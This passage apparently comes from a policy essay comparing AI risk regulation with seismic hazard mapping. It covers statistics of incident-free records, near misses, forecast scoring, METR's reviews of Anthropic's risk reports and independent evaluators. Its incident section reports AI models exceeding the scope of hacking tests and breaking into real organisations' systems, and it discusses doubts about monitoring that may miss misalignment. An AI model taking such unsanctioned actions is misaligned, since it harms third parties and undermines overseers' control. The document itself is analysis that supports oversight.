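Mulargia and colleagues cite tests of the theory that large earthquakes tend to fill "gaps" where a fault has not ruptured recently. Testing the theory at a single subduction zone might take hundreds of years. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, pooled data from all the world's subduction zones and needed only ten years of it to find that the theory did no better than chance.

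### Stated uncertainty that grows with each map

Malhotra (2015), in *Myth of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, complains that USGS has become less certain over time. For a site on firm rock in Los Angeles, he used the 1996, 2002, 2008 and 2014 USGS models to calculate the strongest shaking to expect in 50 years. The spread grew relative to the average with each new model, and by 2014 the average was 0.208 g with a standard deviation of 0.21 g. He suggests this may be because faster computers let USGS include more sources of uncertainty, because more researchers brought more opinions, or because seismologists are still discovering how much they don't know.

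None of these would make the newer maps worse. The 1996 map may have included too little uncertainty, and only later shaking could show which map included the right amount. Much of the spread also comes from chance, because the strongest shaking in 50 years would vary even if seismologists knew every rate exactly.

Malhotra wants design values to change only when the predicted shaking changes by a statistically significant amount, which he judges by comparing the change with the standard deviation. By that measure, even a medium-sized change would require the average to move by about half, so a mistaken value could stay in force for decades. AI risk estimates will probably widen too, as analysts add scenarios that earlier models left out, and a regulator shouldn't treat that as a fault.

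### How long a clean record has to be

AI regulators have no catastrophes to count, but a record without any still puts an upper limit on the rate. The four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. For a constant rate of r per year, the number of quiet years needed is

t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophe is below one in a thousand per year takes 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Those years can be pooled across systems, so 300 independent systems could supply them in a decade. If the record contains one catastrophe, the requirement rises to about 4,700 system-years.

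There are far fewer than 300 independent AI systems. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, so running them for a year is much closer to one system-year of evidence than to a million. Even if ten leading developers counted as fully independent, the test would take 300 years.

A changing risk shortens the useful record further. If the rate of catastrophes doubles every year, it was half as high a year ago and a quarter as high two years ago, so earlier years add little evidence. Even an infinitely long record with no catastrophes is then equivalent to only 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 years at today's rate, and it rules out only current rates above about two catastrophes a year.

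It takes much less evidence to refute an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a regulator announces a total rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is only 2%. If one happened, it would count heavily against the estimate, because the total is a single forecast that the regulator fixed in advance, unlike a site that critics pick out after an earthquake.

One simple way to revise an estimate is to treat it as if it came from an earlier record. The regulator might count its uncertain estimate of 0.01 as half a catastrophe in 50 years, then add new events and years to those totals. Five years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate only to 0.5 / 55 ≈ 0.009. One catastrophe in the first year would raise it to 1.5 / 51 ≈ 0.03. If analysts attributed that increase to more attempts, the tier boundaries would shift as far as if the regulator had cut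 the acceptable limit to a third of its previous value.

### Minor incidents and near misses

Minor incidents happen often enough to count. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the scope of a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 36%). A regulator could compare this figure with a forecast or with the next model's result, but it comes from one exercise without safeguards, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use.

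Incidents that nobody was looking for are harder to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that staff came across while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

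Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That rate is almost meaningless because most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to break into a real system. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model had that chance. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. For estimating how often such mistakes occur, the incidents are closer to one event than to four, like an earthquake and its aftershocks.

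Near misses are useful because a catastrophe usually requires several barriers to fail. If three barriers each fail independently in one attempt in ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts, with none getting past all three barriers, to show that the combined rate is below one in 1,000. They would need only about 30 attempts, with none getting past the barrier being tested, to show that it fails less than one time in ten, or about 90 for all three. This works only if they test each barrier against attempts that could have passed the others, since barriers can fail together.

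### Forecasts of intermediate steps

A regulator can also score forecasters on events that happen often. Stein and colleagues describe a comparison of rain forecasts for Kansas City with how often it actually rained. The National Weather Service's forecasts came close to the observed frequencies, while a local television station predicted rain too often. For AI, forecasters could estimate the chance that someone will break a new model's safeguards within a month, or that a company will report a model escaping from a test environment.

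If forecasters give each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. If those forecasts were right, 20 or more events would happen only about twice in a thousand tries, so 20 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. The forecasters should also have to do better than a simple rule, such as expecting next year's count to equal this year's. Weather forecasts are tested against similar rules.

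Forecasts about AI have already failed one check of this kind. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the median forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high. Analysts can use such errors to correct the early stages of a risk model. But accurate predictions of those stages are only weak evidence that the model is right about the last stages of a catastrophe, which nobody has observed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

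Outside reviewers can't observe the rate of catastrophes either, but they can check whether a company's evidence supports its rating. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026.

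Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

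The doubt about detection matters most to anyone who wants to use such ratings to set tiers. Suppose a company's methods produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially put the chance of high risk at 20% should lower it only to about 14% after seeing a "low" rating. And if the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the rating is weak evidence that the next model's risk will also be low.

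Two other METR reviews from 2026 concern the risk that AI automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the company's reports alone could easily have missed the problems that the two reviews found.

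The ratings would be easier to test if they were numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 1% to 5% and the second means 50% to 70%, the chance of misalignment that nobody mitigates is between 0.3% and 2.5%. Other ranges would fit the text equally well. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the reviewers.

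Numbers would also make corrections easier to follow. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. If Anthropic had given the earlier rating as a probability and stated the filter success rate it assumed, outsiders could have worked out how much the gap raised the risk.

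### Who estimates and who decides

USGS estimates the seismic hazard and separate committees write the rules, so seismologists can update the map after a new fault study without reopening the argument about how much risk to accept.

Mulargia and colleagues warn that this division of labour lets an engineer design to the seismologists' number and blame that number if the building falls. They want owners, developers and engineers to share responsibility for the uncertainty. An AI developer could likewise blame an official estimate, which is a good reason to keep AI developers liable for harm even when a model meets its tier's requirements.

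Having each developer commission its own estimate would be worse. Malhotra counts about 300 published ground-motion models and warns that an owner who pays for a separate study can easily find a combination that lowers the design shaking. AI risk models leave at least as much room for choice.

| What the system needs | Earthquakes in the United States | AI at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
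| A record of events | Instruments record earthquakes whether or not they do damage | State laws mostly require reports of severe incidents, and companies disclose others by choice |
| Access to the evidence | USGS publishes its data and models | Some companies admit outside reviewers |
| A hazard estimate | A public agency calculates yearly rates | Companies mostly rate their own risks in words |
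| Rules | Committees write them, and states and cities adopt them | Legislatures set compute thresholds, and companies set capability thresholds |
| Revision | A new national model every few years | No common cycle, though Anthropic has issued two risk reports this year |

Incident reporting needs the most work. Useful reports would use the same definitions every year and include harmless escapes, failed attacks, the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong, and whether several incidents had the same cause. SB 53 requires much less, and did not even require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

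AI companies might report more of their less serious escapes under an arrangement like the one in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

Access improved during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. That month the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, as well as company hardware and office space. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company has no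 veto over their published risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information, as it did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Amodei has compared evaluators of this kind to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that its ties to company employees have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. A law could protect AI evaluators in the same way, by guaranteeing their access and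 funding them independently of the companies.

The UK AI Security Institute is closer to USGS, since it is a government body that tests models and publishes what goes wrong. To fill the same role, it would also have to turn its results into yearly rates and publish how accurate earlier estimates were.

Such an agency would be hard to staff. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. A public agency would probably have to recruit from the companies it assesses, and it would need rules about how soon its staff could return to them.
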